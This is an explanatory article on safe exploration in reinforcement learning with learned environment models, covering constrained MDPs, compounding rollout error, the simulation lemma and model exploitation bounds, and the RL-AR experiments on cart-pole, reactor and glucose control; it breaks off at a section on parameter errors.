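# Can learned environment models be trained reliably enough for safe exploration?

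## What is a learned environment model, and what does safe exploration ask of it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make decisions that earn more reward. In a simulator, a failed trial wastes only computing time, but on a physical system, such as a chemical reactor or a patient's insulin pump, it can do lasting harm. Safe exploration means gathering the experience needed for learning while staying within safety limits from the start. In one proposed approach, the agent learns a model of its environment, uses it to predict the outcome of each action, and avoids actions predicted to be dangerous. The safety of this approach depends on the accuracy of the predictions, which matters most in situations the agent has rarely or never encountered.

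### States, rewards and safety costs

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) explains the following terms at textbook length. A state *s* describes the environment at one moment. In cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart must balance a hinged pole, the state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and rate of turning. An action *a* is what the agent does next, here a horizontal push on the cart. After each step the agent receives a reward *r*. A policy π is the rule that picks an action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as the pole falling.

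Agents usually give less weight to later rewards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward that arrives *t* steps ahead by γᵗ, so rewards far in the future hardly matter. The effective horizon is about 1/(1−γ) steps. With γ = 0.95, that is 20 steps, or two seconds if each step lasts a tenth of a second.

Safety could enter as a negative reward, but then somebody has to fix the exchange rate in advance. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates the trouble with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. The alternative is to record harm separately, as a safety cost *c*, and to cap it. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this approach, constrained reinforcement learning, as the main formalism for the field. Its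 mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In the version that Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use, the agent looks for the policy π that solves:

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over the randomness in the environment and the policy, and *d* is the safety budget. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

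The cap limits only the average cost, so it still allows individual failures. If a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, then ignoring discounting, a cap of 0.1 permits a policy that crashes in one episode out of ten. Similarly, *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains that for a reactor with a maximum temperature, a constraint on expected cost does not forbid any single excursion above the maximum. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore adds a threshold on the cost of each executed action. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks safety guarantees from never violating a constraint, to satisfying it with a stated probability, to merely encouraging safety. A cap on expected cost belongs to the last and weakest level.

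Whichever safety guarantee one picks, safe exploration requires it to hold throughout learning. Wendl and colleagues require the policy that the agent runs in each episode to meet the budget, starting with the first episode, though the agent may perform poorly while it learns.

### World models and rollouts

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry internal working models of the world, and Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990 combined model learning, planning and acting in one loop. The term "world model" now covers very different systems, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. For safe exploration, it is enough to define a world model narrowly, as a learned model that predicts what the environment does next, given its current state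 and an action. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller definition, in which the model may also predict observations, reward, safety cost and whether the episode ends.

A single prediction rarely settles whether an action is safe, because the harm may come later. The agent therefore chains predictions into a rollout. In cart-pole, for example, the agent measures the true state s₀ and considers a push a₀. The model *f̂* predicts the next state, ŝ₁ = f̂(s₀, a₀). The agent then picks a second push a₁ and feeds the predicted state back into the model, which gives ŝ₂ = f̂(ŝ₁, a₁), and so on for as many steps as the horizon covers. At each step it checks whether the predicted cart has run off its rail or the predicted pole has fallen. Every prediction after the first starts from a state that is already slightly wrong, so errors can grow over the rollout (compounding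 error).

Many models return a spread around each prediction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts how much each state variable will change and attaches a variance to that prediction. Part of the variance reflects real randomness, such as sensor noise. The rest is epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce.

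Environment models differ widely in how much is known before the agent starts acting. An estimated model has known equations, but its parameters may be wrong. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, give the example of drug dosing, where records from earlier patients supply a model of how the body responds, but a new patient may respond differently. Only a few parameters then remain to be learned. Tian and colleagues concede that even this is optimistic, because real systems also contain effects that the equations leave out.

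A model trained from scratch starts with no such equations and no pretrained network. It learns only from data from the system itself, and away from those data little constrains its predictions beyond general assumptions such as smoothness. Goodall's Gaussian processes are of this type, although his method also starts with a safe controller. Other models combine prior knowledge with learning. Brunke and colleagues, for example, write the true dynamics as f = f̄ + f̂, where engineers supply f̄ and the system must learn the unknown part f̂ from data, so a smaller f̂ leaves less to learn.

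A third option is to start from a network already trained on a large body of other data, often internet video, and adapt it to the system. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues that only the internet offers physical data of sufficient diversity. Such a model may well predict that an unsupported cup will fall, even if its training data never showed this robot dropping one. But the paper also warns that safety-critical failures and rare faults may never appear in a fixed training set. Good predictions from an estimated model are weak evidence about a model trained from scratch, because the estimated model's accuracy may come mostly from its equations.

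### Why trial and error has to fail first

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard statement of the safe exploration problem. Every learning agent must sometimes take actions that do not look best on current information, in order to learn from them. The agent does not understand the consequences of these actions well, which makes them both informative and dangerous. The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

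Common exploration rules don't make this distinction. Some occasionally pick an action at random, and others treat untried actions as promising until experience shows otherwise. Amodei and colleagues add that more sophisticated strategies, which pursue one line of exploration over many steps, could do more harm than random actions. Engineers often hard-code a safe response to known dangers. For example, a robot helicopter can override its learned policy and gain altitude whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when there are few ways to fail and the designers know them all, but they are unlikely to foresee every way that an agent running a power grid could fail.

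Adding a safety cost does not by itself solve the problem. A model-free agent, which learns directly from outcomes without predicting them, has to estimate an action's cost from the costs it has recorded. Before the first accident, every recorded cost is zero, and an estimate fitted to those zeros does not predict the danger at the end of the rail. The scheme in *Safety Gym* also depends on past accidents, since it raises the collision penalty after the car has had too many collisions.

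In simulations by Tian and colleagues, Constrained Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm for CMDPs, failed on average in about 22 of its first 100 training episodes on cart-pole and in all 100 on a chemical reactor. Soft Actor-Critic, which disregards safety during training, failed in 99 on the same reactor, so the constraint did not reduce early failures there. On a blood-glucose task with two hormones, the constrained algorithm failed more often than the unconstrained one, in 72 episodes compared with 59.

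To avoid even a first failure, an agent needs knowledge that it didn't get by failing. Amodei and colleagues think such knowledge is often available. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a book instead of a tiger. A learned environment model is one way to store this knowledge.

### Practice, planning, shields and pessimism

The most direct way to use a model is to let the agent practise in it. The agent does its trial and error in the model's rollouts, where it can crash any number of times, and takes only the resulting policy into the real world. Murphy reports that Dreamer 4, a recent system of this type, learned a model of the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play by humans, who had therefore already done the exploring. It then refined its policy using only rollouts in that model. A model used for practice has to predict reward and cost in every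 state the changing policy reaches, including accidents, because the policy learns what an accident is only from the model. Goodall makes this easier by starting rollouts from states the agent has really visited and keeping them fairly short. Whatever the policy learns from wrong predictions stays in it after practice ends. When Tian and colleagues let model-free algorithms practise in an estimated model first, the algorithms failed less often in the actual environment, but with one exception they still failed.

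Model predictive control (MPC) keeps the model in use while the agent acts. At every step the controller solves a small optimisation problem, which Tian and colleagues write in essence as:

minimise Σₖ J(sₖ, aₖ) + J_N(s_N)  subject to  sₖ₊₁ = f̃(sₖ, aₖ) and g(sₖ) ≥ 0

The sum runs over the next *N* steps, J penalizes poor task performance at each step, J_N scores the state at the end of the plan, *f̃* is the model, and *g* is zero or positive exactly when a state is safe. The controller carries out only the first action of the plan, then measures the new state and plans again, so errors don't build up beyond one plan. The model must be accurate over *N* steps in the quantities that *g* depends on, especially near the safety limit, and *N* must be large enough for the plan to reach any danger an action causes. If insulin acts after a long delay, a plan shorter than the delay will miss the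 low blood sugar that follows an overdose.

The optimiser also searches widely and can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, a problem known as model exploitation. The model must therefore also be accurate away from the path the system would normally take. One refinement, tube-based MPC, tightens the safety limits enough to absorb a known maximum model error. Brunke and colleagues describe the resulting guarantee, which holds only while the true error stays under that maximum.

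A shield overrides the learning policy only when it proposes a dangerous action. Goodall's version relies on a backup policy, a controller that can keep the system inside a certain safe region indefinitely. Before the learner acts, the shield checks whether the state is recoverable, meaning that if the learner takes this one action and the backup policy then takes over, the system will return to the safe region within *N* steps without leaving the permitted states on the way. To check this, the shield uses the model to predict the states that would follow under the backup policy and draws an uncertainty region around each one. If any of these regions extends beyond the permitted states, or the last one does not fit inside the safe region, the backup policy acts instead.

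This demands less of the model, which has to predict only how one simple controller behaves, not the later choices of a changing policy. The predictions must still extend far enough ahead to cover the return from the edge of the explored states to safety. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Goodall set *N* at 100 steps. The permitted risk also accumulates over an episode, so a risk of one in 10,000 at each step guarantees only a 90 per cent probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps. This figure assumes the model is calibrated, meaning that the true next state falls outside its stated error bounds no more often than it predicts.

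Pessimism adds the model's uncertainty to the estimated cost. Wendl and colleagues consider all models consistent with the data so far and define the backup policy's pessimistic cost as its cost under the worst of them. Finding the worst model is intractable, so they use the average model and add a penalty to the cost at each step, giving c(s, a) + λ‖σ(s, a)‖, where σ is the epistemic uncertainty. During an episode, the agent adds the cost already incurred to the pessimistic cost of taking the proposed action and then following the backup policy. When the total reaches the budget *d*, the agent switches to the backup policy. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets a similar effect by sampling several plausible models and requiring the policy to be safe under all of them.

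Under pessimism, the average prediction can be poor as long as σ is large wherever it is poor. But the horizon is long, because the cost is summed over the whole discounted future. In the proof by Wendl and colleagues, the penalty weight λ contains the factor γ/(1−γ), which is 19 at γ = 0.95 and 99 at γ = 0.99. λ also grows with the square root of the number of state variables. A long horizon or a large state therefore makes the penalty for the same uncertainty much larger, and an agent penalized too heavily will hand control to the backup policy early and learn little.

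All four methods depend most on the model's predictions in states where it has the least data. An agent explores to reach these states, and both *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* and the method of Wendl and colleagues deliberately steer it towards them, because new data improve the model most there. Goodall's agent violated its safety limits for a time early in training, before the model was well calibrated. Staying safe doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that never crosses a safety limit collects no data from beyond it. A model trained from scratch on that agent's experience therefore has to extrapolate where a wrong prediction does the most damage.

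## How much does a small model error matter over a long horizon?

Even where a model has plenty of data, its prediction of the next step is slightly off. Over a fifty-step rollout, these errors may remain negligible or compound until the prediction is useless, depending largely on how the system responds to small disturbances.

### How errors grow along a rollout

Suppose the model's one-step prediction is never off by more than *e*, for any state and action. Suppose also that taking the same action in two different states multiplies the distance between them by at most *L*, the Lipschitz constant. Two states one centimetre apart can then be up to 1.1 centimetres apart after one step if *L* = 1.1, but they always move closer together if *L* = 0.9.

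Let Eₜ be the distance between the predicted and the true state after *t* steps. The next prediction starts from the wrong state, so the step stretches the old error by at most *L*, and the model adds a new error of at most *e*:

Eₜ₊₁ ≤ L·Eₜ + e

The rollout starts from a measured state, so E₀ = 0. It follows that E₁ ≤ e, E₂ ≤ e(1 + L) and E₃ ≤ e(1 + L + L²). After *H* steps, the geometric series adds up to:

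E_H ≤ e(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1)

At *L* = 1 this becomes e·H. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved the same bound for systems with random transitions. They measured error by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. They also showed that *L* can be the smaller of the model's constant and the environment's.

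For e = 0.01 and a horizon of 50 steps, the bound is about 0.10 at L = 0.9, 0.5 at L = 1, and 11.6 at L = 1.1. At L = 0.9, it never exceeds 0.1, however long the rollout, because old errors fade. At L = 1.1, it eventually doubles about every seven steps. Reducing e through better training also helps much less at L = 1.1 than at L = 1. If the task tolerates an error of 0.5, cutting e to 0.001 extends the guaranteed usable horizon from 18 steps to 41 at L = 1.1, and from 50 steps to 500 at L = 1.

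Developers can limit a neural network's Lipschitz constant during training, and Asadi and colleagues report experiments in which this helped. But if the limit is too low to match how fast an unstable system drives states apart, it causes one-step errors. Suppose the real system stretches the distance between two states from 1 to 1.1, while the model can stretch it to at most 0.9. The model's two predictions are then at least 0.2 too close together, so at least one of them is off by 0.1 or more, which is at least ten times the *e* in the example.

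The formula does not include the number of state variables. A thousand-variable system in which disturbances die out can be easier to predict far ahead than a pole balanced upright, which has few variables but amplifies every small tilt. The number of variables still matters indirectly, because a model with more of them usually needs more data to reach the same *e*.

The derivation above assumes a fixed sequence of actions, but a policy that reacts to the state can also change *L* by pulling nearby trajectories together. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a bound on the error in predicted reward that contains the factor 1/(1 − γη), where a smaller η means that the policy and the model's dynamics together pull trajectories together more strongly. At γ = 0.99, this factor is about 9 for η = 0.9 and 100 for η = 1. A backup policy that steadily returns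 the system to a safe region is therefore likely to be easier to predict than a policy that explores.

### Worst case and typical case

The bound assumes the largest possible error at every step, in the direction that the system amplifies most. Asadi and colleagues show that deterministic linear models can reach it, so tightening it requires further assumptions. In practice, errors often partly cancel. If the errors at L = 1 were independent and random, with a typical size of 0.01, the error after 50 steps would be around 0.07 instead of 0.5. Errors don't cancel this way if the model is wrong in the same direction every time.

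*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) gives an extreme example of the gap. Its models predict the states of many connected units, such as software tools that call one another. Every synthetic graph had 50 nodes with eight numbers each, so the state always had 400 variables and only the connections differed. The estimated amplification factor, which corresponds to *L*, ranged from 8.7 when the nodes formed a chain to 225 when every node was connected to every other.

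Even with a factor of 8.7, the bound allows the error after 32 steps to be more than 10²⁹ times the one-step error. Yet Song and Cai measured a median squared error of between 0.00017 and 0.0005 at 32 steps, with almost no growth after step 4. For comparison, the simulator's random noise had a variance of 0.0001 per step. The fully connected graph had by far the highest factor but the lowest error. When the researchers injected disturbances into rollouts on fixed graphs, the disturbances quickly died out, which suggests that the effective *L* was below 1 and the estimate was far too high.

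Some rollouts still diverged. On scale-free graphs, where a few hubs have many of the connections, rollouts diverged with all three random seeds, even though the estimated factor was only 24. These failures matter more for safety than the median does, and neither the median error nor the estimated factor identified them. Developers therefore need measured error curves for their particular system, including the worst runs.

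### From wrong predictions to wrong decisions

A prediction error harms the agent only if it changes a decision. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced the simulation lemma, which links prediction errors to decisions. It applies to environments with a finite number of states, where a model is a table of transition probabilities and average rewards. If every entry is accurate enough, the total reward of any policy in the model is within a chosen tolerance ε of its total reward in the real environment.

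The required accuracy is on the order of (ε/(N·T·G))², where *N* is the number of states, *T* the horizon and *G* the largest total reward obtainable within it. In their proof, Kearns and Singh call a state "known" once the agent has tried each action there on the order of (N·T·G/ε)⁴ times. Doubling the number of states multiplies this count by 16. Doubling the horizon can multiply it by 256, because *G* may double too. *N* also gets large quickly, since dividing each of cart-pole's four state variables into ten ranges already gives 10,000 states.

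Their algorithm was not meant to be safe. In a new state the agent takes an arbitrary action, and on later visits it takes the action it has tried least there. A state becomes known only after the agent has repeatedly tried every action in it, including the dangerous ones.

Later work uses a simpler form of the lemma. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the most probability the model misplaces among next states for any state and action. If the model's rewards are correct, the usual bound on the error in a policy's discounted total reward is γδ/(1−γ)². This bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats this growth as a major problem of model learning.

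Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the usual bound is far too pessimistic at long horizons. With h = 1/(1−γ) for the effective horizon, their bound is:

error ≤ h − h/(1 + (h−1)δ)

For a horizon of h = 100 steps and a per-step model error of δ = 0.02, the usual bound on the error in predicted total reward is 198, although the total reward cannot exceed 100. Lobel and Parr's bound is about 66. The usual proof adds another δ of misplaced probability at every step, so the total can exceed 1. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, which is the share of probability on which the model and the real environment still agree. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1−δ of the overlap, so at least (1−δ)ᵗ remains after *t* steps.

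No tighter bound is possible, which Lobel and Parr prove by comparing two systems with two states each. In one, the system stays forever in a state with reward 1. In the other, it moves with probability δ at each step to a state with reward 0 and stays there. The bound is symmetric, so either system can be the real one and the other the model. For example, a real machine might have a 1 per cent chance per step of breaking down permanently, which the model leaves out. At an effective horizon of 100 steps, the model predicts a total reward of 100, while the true value is about 50. A model that omits a rare, permanent failure is thus a worst case for the lemma.

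An agent that picks the best policy according to the model can do worse than the truly best policy by up to twice the bound. The inequality also holds when a safety cost between 0 and 1 replaces the reward. With γ = 0.95 (so h = 20) and δ = 0.001, a policy's predicted cost can then be off by up to 0.37. An agent with a safety budget of 0.1 could not use this bound alone to certify even a policy with a predicted cost of zero. That would require δ below about 0.00026. The factor h−1 in the bound equals γ/(1−γ), which also appears in the pessimism penalty of Wendl and colleagues.

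δ is a poor measure of error for continuous systems. Asadi and colleagues give the example of an environment that randomly moves the state up or down by a fixed amount, and a model that gets this amount slightly wrong. From a given state, the model puts all its probability on the wrong next states, so δ = 1 however small the difference. The same happens in noise-free cart-pole whenever a prediction is even slightly wrong.

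Their own bound avoids this problem by using distance. It limits the error in total reward to γK·e/((1−γ)(1−γL)), where *K* is the most the reward can change per unit of distance. But it requires γL < 1, so at γ = 0.95 it fails once *L* reaches about 1.05. It also requires the reward to change gradually, whereas a safety cost often jumps from 0 to 1, for example at the end of the cart's rail. Designers can instead keep the predicted state at least Eₜ away from the limit. In the earlier example, with distances in metres, that margin after 50 steps would be about 10 centimetres at L = 0.9 and 11.6 metres at L = 1.1.

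### Model exploitation and the safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition of model exploitation. Let J(π) be the expected discounted reward of policy π in reality, and Ĵ(π) its expected discounted reward in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which:

J(π) > J(π′)  and  Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

π is actually better than π′, but an agent that trusts the model prefers π′. A model is exploitable when it ranks policies in the wrong order, which even very small errors may cause. Overestimating every policy's value by the same amount doesn't make a model exploitable, because the order stays the same.

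The paper proves that exploitation is unavoidable on any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning some policy and all policies that differ from it only slightly in their action probabilities. The only exceptions are when the model's ranking of all policies in the set matches their real ranking exactly, or when all of them earn the same reward in the model or in reality.

The proof relies on J and Ĵ changing smoothly with the action probabilities. At each policy, the gradient of J is the direction of change that improves real performance fastest, and the gradient of Ĵ is the equivalent for predicted performance. The paper shows that if the two gradients point the same way at every policy, J and Ĵ must rank all policies in the same order. Otherwise, at some policy there is a small change that raises predicted performance and lowers real performance. A small step from that policy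 in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order.

Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies, or to policies that almost always choose the same action in a given state, doesn't help, because these sets also contain open subsets. An agent that chooses from a short list of policies may avoid the problem, but the paper finds no general condition that guarantees this.

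Many such reversals are harmless, because the two policies are almost equally good. The paper therefore introduces a tolerance ε and counts a reversal only if both gaps exceed it, so that π is better by more than ε in reality and worse by more than ε in the model. The two gaps can exceed ε only if the model misjudges the value of at least one of the two policies by more than ε. Setting the bound of Lobel and Parr equal to ε and solving for the effective horizon gives the safe horizon:

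H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2

If the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is at most H(ε, δ), no reversal larger than ε can occur on any set of policies. For ε = 1, the reward of one perfect step, H(ε, δ) = 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of δ = 0.01 then allows an effective horizon of 11 steps, and δ = 0.0001 allows 101, so planning about ten times further ahead requires a model a hundred times more accurate.

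This is partly because a fixed tolerance gets stricter as the horizon grows. One unit of reward is 9 per cent of the maximum at 11 steps, but only 1 per cent at 101. The paper also gives a simpler rule, under which the effective horizon is safe if it is below √(ε/δ). If the tolerance is a fixed share *p* of the maximum total reward, then ε = p·h, and the rule becomes h < p/δ. A horizon ten times longer now requires a model only ten times more accurate. The exact formula gives slightly longer horizons:

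| Model error δ | Safe horizon at ε = 1 | Safe horizon at ε = 10% of maximum total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

A tolerance that grows with episode length suits ordinary performance, where losing a tenth of the reward may be acceptable. For safety, the fixed tolerance is usually the relevant one. If an operator accepts one accident in a thousand episodes, that limit stays the same when episodes get longer.

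Like the Lipschitz bound, the safe horizon describes the worst case. The paper compares it with actual reversals in a three-state example with an effective horizon of 10. In one pair of transition models with δ = 0.81, the largest reversal was 0.66, although the theorem allows up to 8.79. In another pair, with δ = 0.64, the largest reversal was 4.35, more than 40 per cent of the maximum total reward. In a third pair, with δ = 0.14, the rankings agreed completely. So δ limits the worst possible exploitation, but a model with a smaller δ can still produce a larger reversal.

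The theorem applies only to environments with finitely many states and actions, and extending it to continuous ones such as cart-pole remains future work. It also defines δ as the error for the worst combination of state and action. A model trained from scratch may be almost completely wrong about an action that the agent has never tried in some state. At δ = 1, the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε, or two steps at ε = 1. Without prior knowledge, the agent could establish a small δ only by trying every action in every state, which safe exploration has to avoid.

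The theorem also concerns the ranking of policies by value, and a correct ranking does not prevent breaches of a safety limit. If the reward ignores a hazard, the best policy may encounter it both in the model and in reality. Wang and colleagues call this a specification error. They distinguish it from cost underestimation, where the cost function includes the hazard but the model underestimates it. A more accurate model corrects only the underestimation. If safety cost replaces reward, the theorem limits how wrong the model can be about which of two policies is safer, but only in terms of average cost.

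*When World Models Lie* (2026) points out that prediction errors can also make a shield based on learned safety estimates too cautious or, more dangerously, overconfident in unsafe regions. The paper proposes estimating the model's prediction error while the system is running and correcting the safety estimate accordingly. This requires observations that reveal the error before it causes harm, but not a bound on the model's worst-case error.

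### Does the model have to be right about everything?

The simulation lemma and the safe horizon count every error in the predicted next state, including errors that affect no decision. A robot that carries boxes doesn't need to predict the flicker of a ceiling lamp. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue that a model with limited capacity should devote it to what planning uses.

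A planner typically works with a value function *v*, which estimates the future reward from each state, and repeatedly updates it. For an action *a* in state *s*, the update is:

r(s, a) + γ·E[v(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over possible outcomes. A policy's update averages this over the actions the policy may take. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of value functions, if they give the same updates for all of them, even if the models differ in every other way. Grimm and colleagues prove that fitting a model to observed transitions in the usual way can miss an available value-equivalent model, because the fit uses capacity on irrelevant detail. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) extends the idea to models that give every policy its correct value, so a policy that is optimal in such a model is also optimal in reality.

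This is the strongest reason to think that the bounds above are stricter than necessary. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) similarly argues that preserving the information that changes which action is right matters more than realistically predicting ever more futures.

However, the simplification works only for the policies and value functions the developer planned for. As these sets grow, fewer models qualify, until only the true one is left. With 100 states and two actions, a table of transition probabilities has 19,800 free numbers. According to Grimm and colleagues' formula, matching the updates of ten independent value functions for both actions still leaves up to 18,000 of them free. Determining the whole table takes 100 independent value functions. An exploring agent keeps changing its policy, so it keeps relying on predictions that may never have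 needed to be accurate before.

Rare hazards are especially easy for a model to miss, because the update contains only an average. Suppose an action causes an accident with cost 1 in one case out of a thousand. A model can match the average cost by assigning the action a cost of 0.001 every time and never predicting an accident. This is good enough for an agent with a cap on expected cost. But a planner or shield that checks whether predicted states are safe would not reject the action, because the accident never occurs in the model.

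Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a model which matches only average values guarantees optimal planning only for goals that depend on the average alone. In their example, one action brings a reward of +1 or −1 at random, and the model replaces it with a steady reward of 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the true total reward is spread evenly between −2 and 2, while the model always predicts 0. A cautious agent would avoid the gamble in reality but has no reason to avoid it in the model. For goals that give extra weight to bad outcomes, they also construct environments in which planning with such a model loses a fixed fraction of the largest possible total reward, from every starting state.

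Their remedy is to match the whole distribution of total reward. Doing so would be enough for any attitude to risk, but it is intractable in general, so they also propose a practical version that matches selected statistics of the distribution. With this version, the designer must decide in advance which risks the model should preserve.

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, studied common objectives for training environment models, including the one used by MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a learned model. They proved that these objectives, as normally used, do not always lead to the correct model and value function, and proposed corrections. They also found that a model without randomness can be enough to predict values accurately, though learning a well-calibrated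 probabilistic model still has advantages. The difference matters greatly for safety, because a model that predicts a single next state for each action cannot represent an accident that happens one time in a thousand.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's model generally could not evaluate policies accurately, and that it did worse the more a policy differed from those that had collected the training data. MuZero's learned policy partly compensates for this by steering the search towards moves for which the model is more accurate, but exploration works against this safeguard because it favours less familiar moves.

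## What has been shown on cart-pole, a chemical reactor and glucose control?

Tian and colleagues tested how much model error a working controller can tolerate, which worst-case bounds don't show. They used four small simulated systems, and their method, RL-AR (reinforcement learning with adaptive regularization), had no failures in early training on any of them. But the estimated model it planned with had the correct equations from the start, and only some of its parameters were wrong. In other experiments on cart-pole, the agent had to learn part or all of the dynamics.

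### The four tasks

In cart-pole, the agent chooses a push every 0.02 seconds. The pole starts at a tilt of 6 degrees. Once the pole is falling, its tilt grows by about 8 per cent per step unless the agent corrects it.

The continuous stirred tank reactor is a 10-litre vessel in which substance A turns into the desired product B. Some of B then breaks down, and some of A turns into a by-product instead. The agent observes the concentrations of A and B and the temperatures of the reactor and its cooling jacket. Every three minutes it adjusts the feed and the heat flow to keep B at the target concentration. The reactions speed up as the reactor warms, and two of the three give off heat, so overheating can reinforce itself.

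In the glucose task, a simulated patient has just eaten, and the agent doses insulin every ten minutes. It observes the blood glucose level, the change since the last reading and the time since the meal. Insulin acts after a long delay and can only lower glucose. The two-hormone version adds glucagon, which raises it. The agent still observes the same three quantities, but the simulated body has 12 internal variables, 11 of them hidden.

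| Task | Observed variables | Internal variables | Actions | Length of each MPC plan | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.4 seconds | Cart more than 2.4 m from the centre, or pole tilted too far |
| Reactor | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 hour | A or B outside 0.1–2 mol/L, reactor outside 50–200 °C, or jacket outside 50–150 °C |
| Glucose | 3 | 3 | 1 | 16.7 hours | Glucose below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL |
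| Two-hormone glucose | 3 | 12 | 2 | 3.3 hours | Glucose below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL |

An episode ends in failure as soon as one of these values leaves its range. The exact limit for the pole's tilt is unclear because the paper's formula gives 6 degrees, which is also the starting tilt, while the standard version of the task allows 12.

The glucose limits are extremely wide. Doctors usually consider glucose below 70 mg/dL low, so a patient could become dangerously ill without it counting as a failure. In the one-hormone task, glucose cannot even reach the upper limit. According to the paper's equations, the meal adds at most 400 mg/dL to a resting level of 138, so a patient who received no insulin would peak at about 538. A controller can therefore fail only by giving a massive overdose, and one that gave no insulin would never fail. The reward also penalizes milder highs and lows, so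 it measures treatment quality better than the failure count does.

### How RL-AR works

RL-AR runs two controllers side by side. One is an MPC controller that plans with the estimated model. The other is the model-free agent Soft Actor-Critic, which learns in the actual environment. In each state *s*, RL-AR blends their two actions:

a(s) = β(s)·a_MPC(s) + (1 − β(s))·a_learned(s)

The weight β(s) starts at 0.999 or more in every state, so MPC has almost complete control at first. As the agent gains experience, it estimates how much future reward each action brings and shifts β towards the blend with the highest estimate. Frequently visited states influence β most, so β tends to stay high in rarely visited states, which keeps MPC in control there. The learning rate for β is also 60 times lower than the rate for the learned policy, which slows the shift away from MPC. On glucose control, β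 eventually fell to about zero, leaving the learned policy in full control.

Tian and colleagues prove that the blended policy's expected reward differs from that of MPC by at most an amount proportional to 1 − β, which limits how much a poor learned policy can reduce reward early on. But the theorem does not guarantee that the system stays within its safety limits. MPC checks its own plan against those limits, but nothing checks the blended action. The learner is penalized heavily for failing, but a run without failures gives it no examples of that penalty, so its reward estimates near the limits are extrapolations. The safety of the handover has therefore been shown only by experiment.

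The table gives the average number of failures in the first 100 training episodes, over five runs with different random seeds:

| Method | Glucose | Two-hormone glucose | Reactor | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-AR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MPC alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Soft Actor-Critic, which ignores safety | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |
| Residual Policy Learning | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
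| Constrained Policy Optimization | 8.0 | 72.4 | 100.0 | 21.8 |
| SEditor | 6.8 | 74.6 | 97.2 | 17.4 |

MPC alone never failed either, so the estimated model was already good enough to keep all four systems within their limits. RL-AR improved performance without losing that safety, earning more reward than MPC after training. It also matched Soft Actor-Critic on cart-pole and beat it on the other three tasks.

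The gradual handover seems to matter. Residual Policy Learning also starts from an MPC policy, but it adds a learned correction with no weight to limit it, and it failed in about 4 to 8 out of 100 episodes.

The model-free methods still failed even after practising in the estimated model. The only exception was on the one-hormone glucose task, where SEditor, which learns to edit unsafe actions, succeeded. After practice, the model-free methods continued exploring without a model-based controller to constrain them.

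### How wrong were the estimated models?

Tian and colleagues emphasize that RL-AR stayed safe even though some parameters were off by more than 60 per cent. But the paper's equations show that some of these errors cancelled out.

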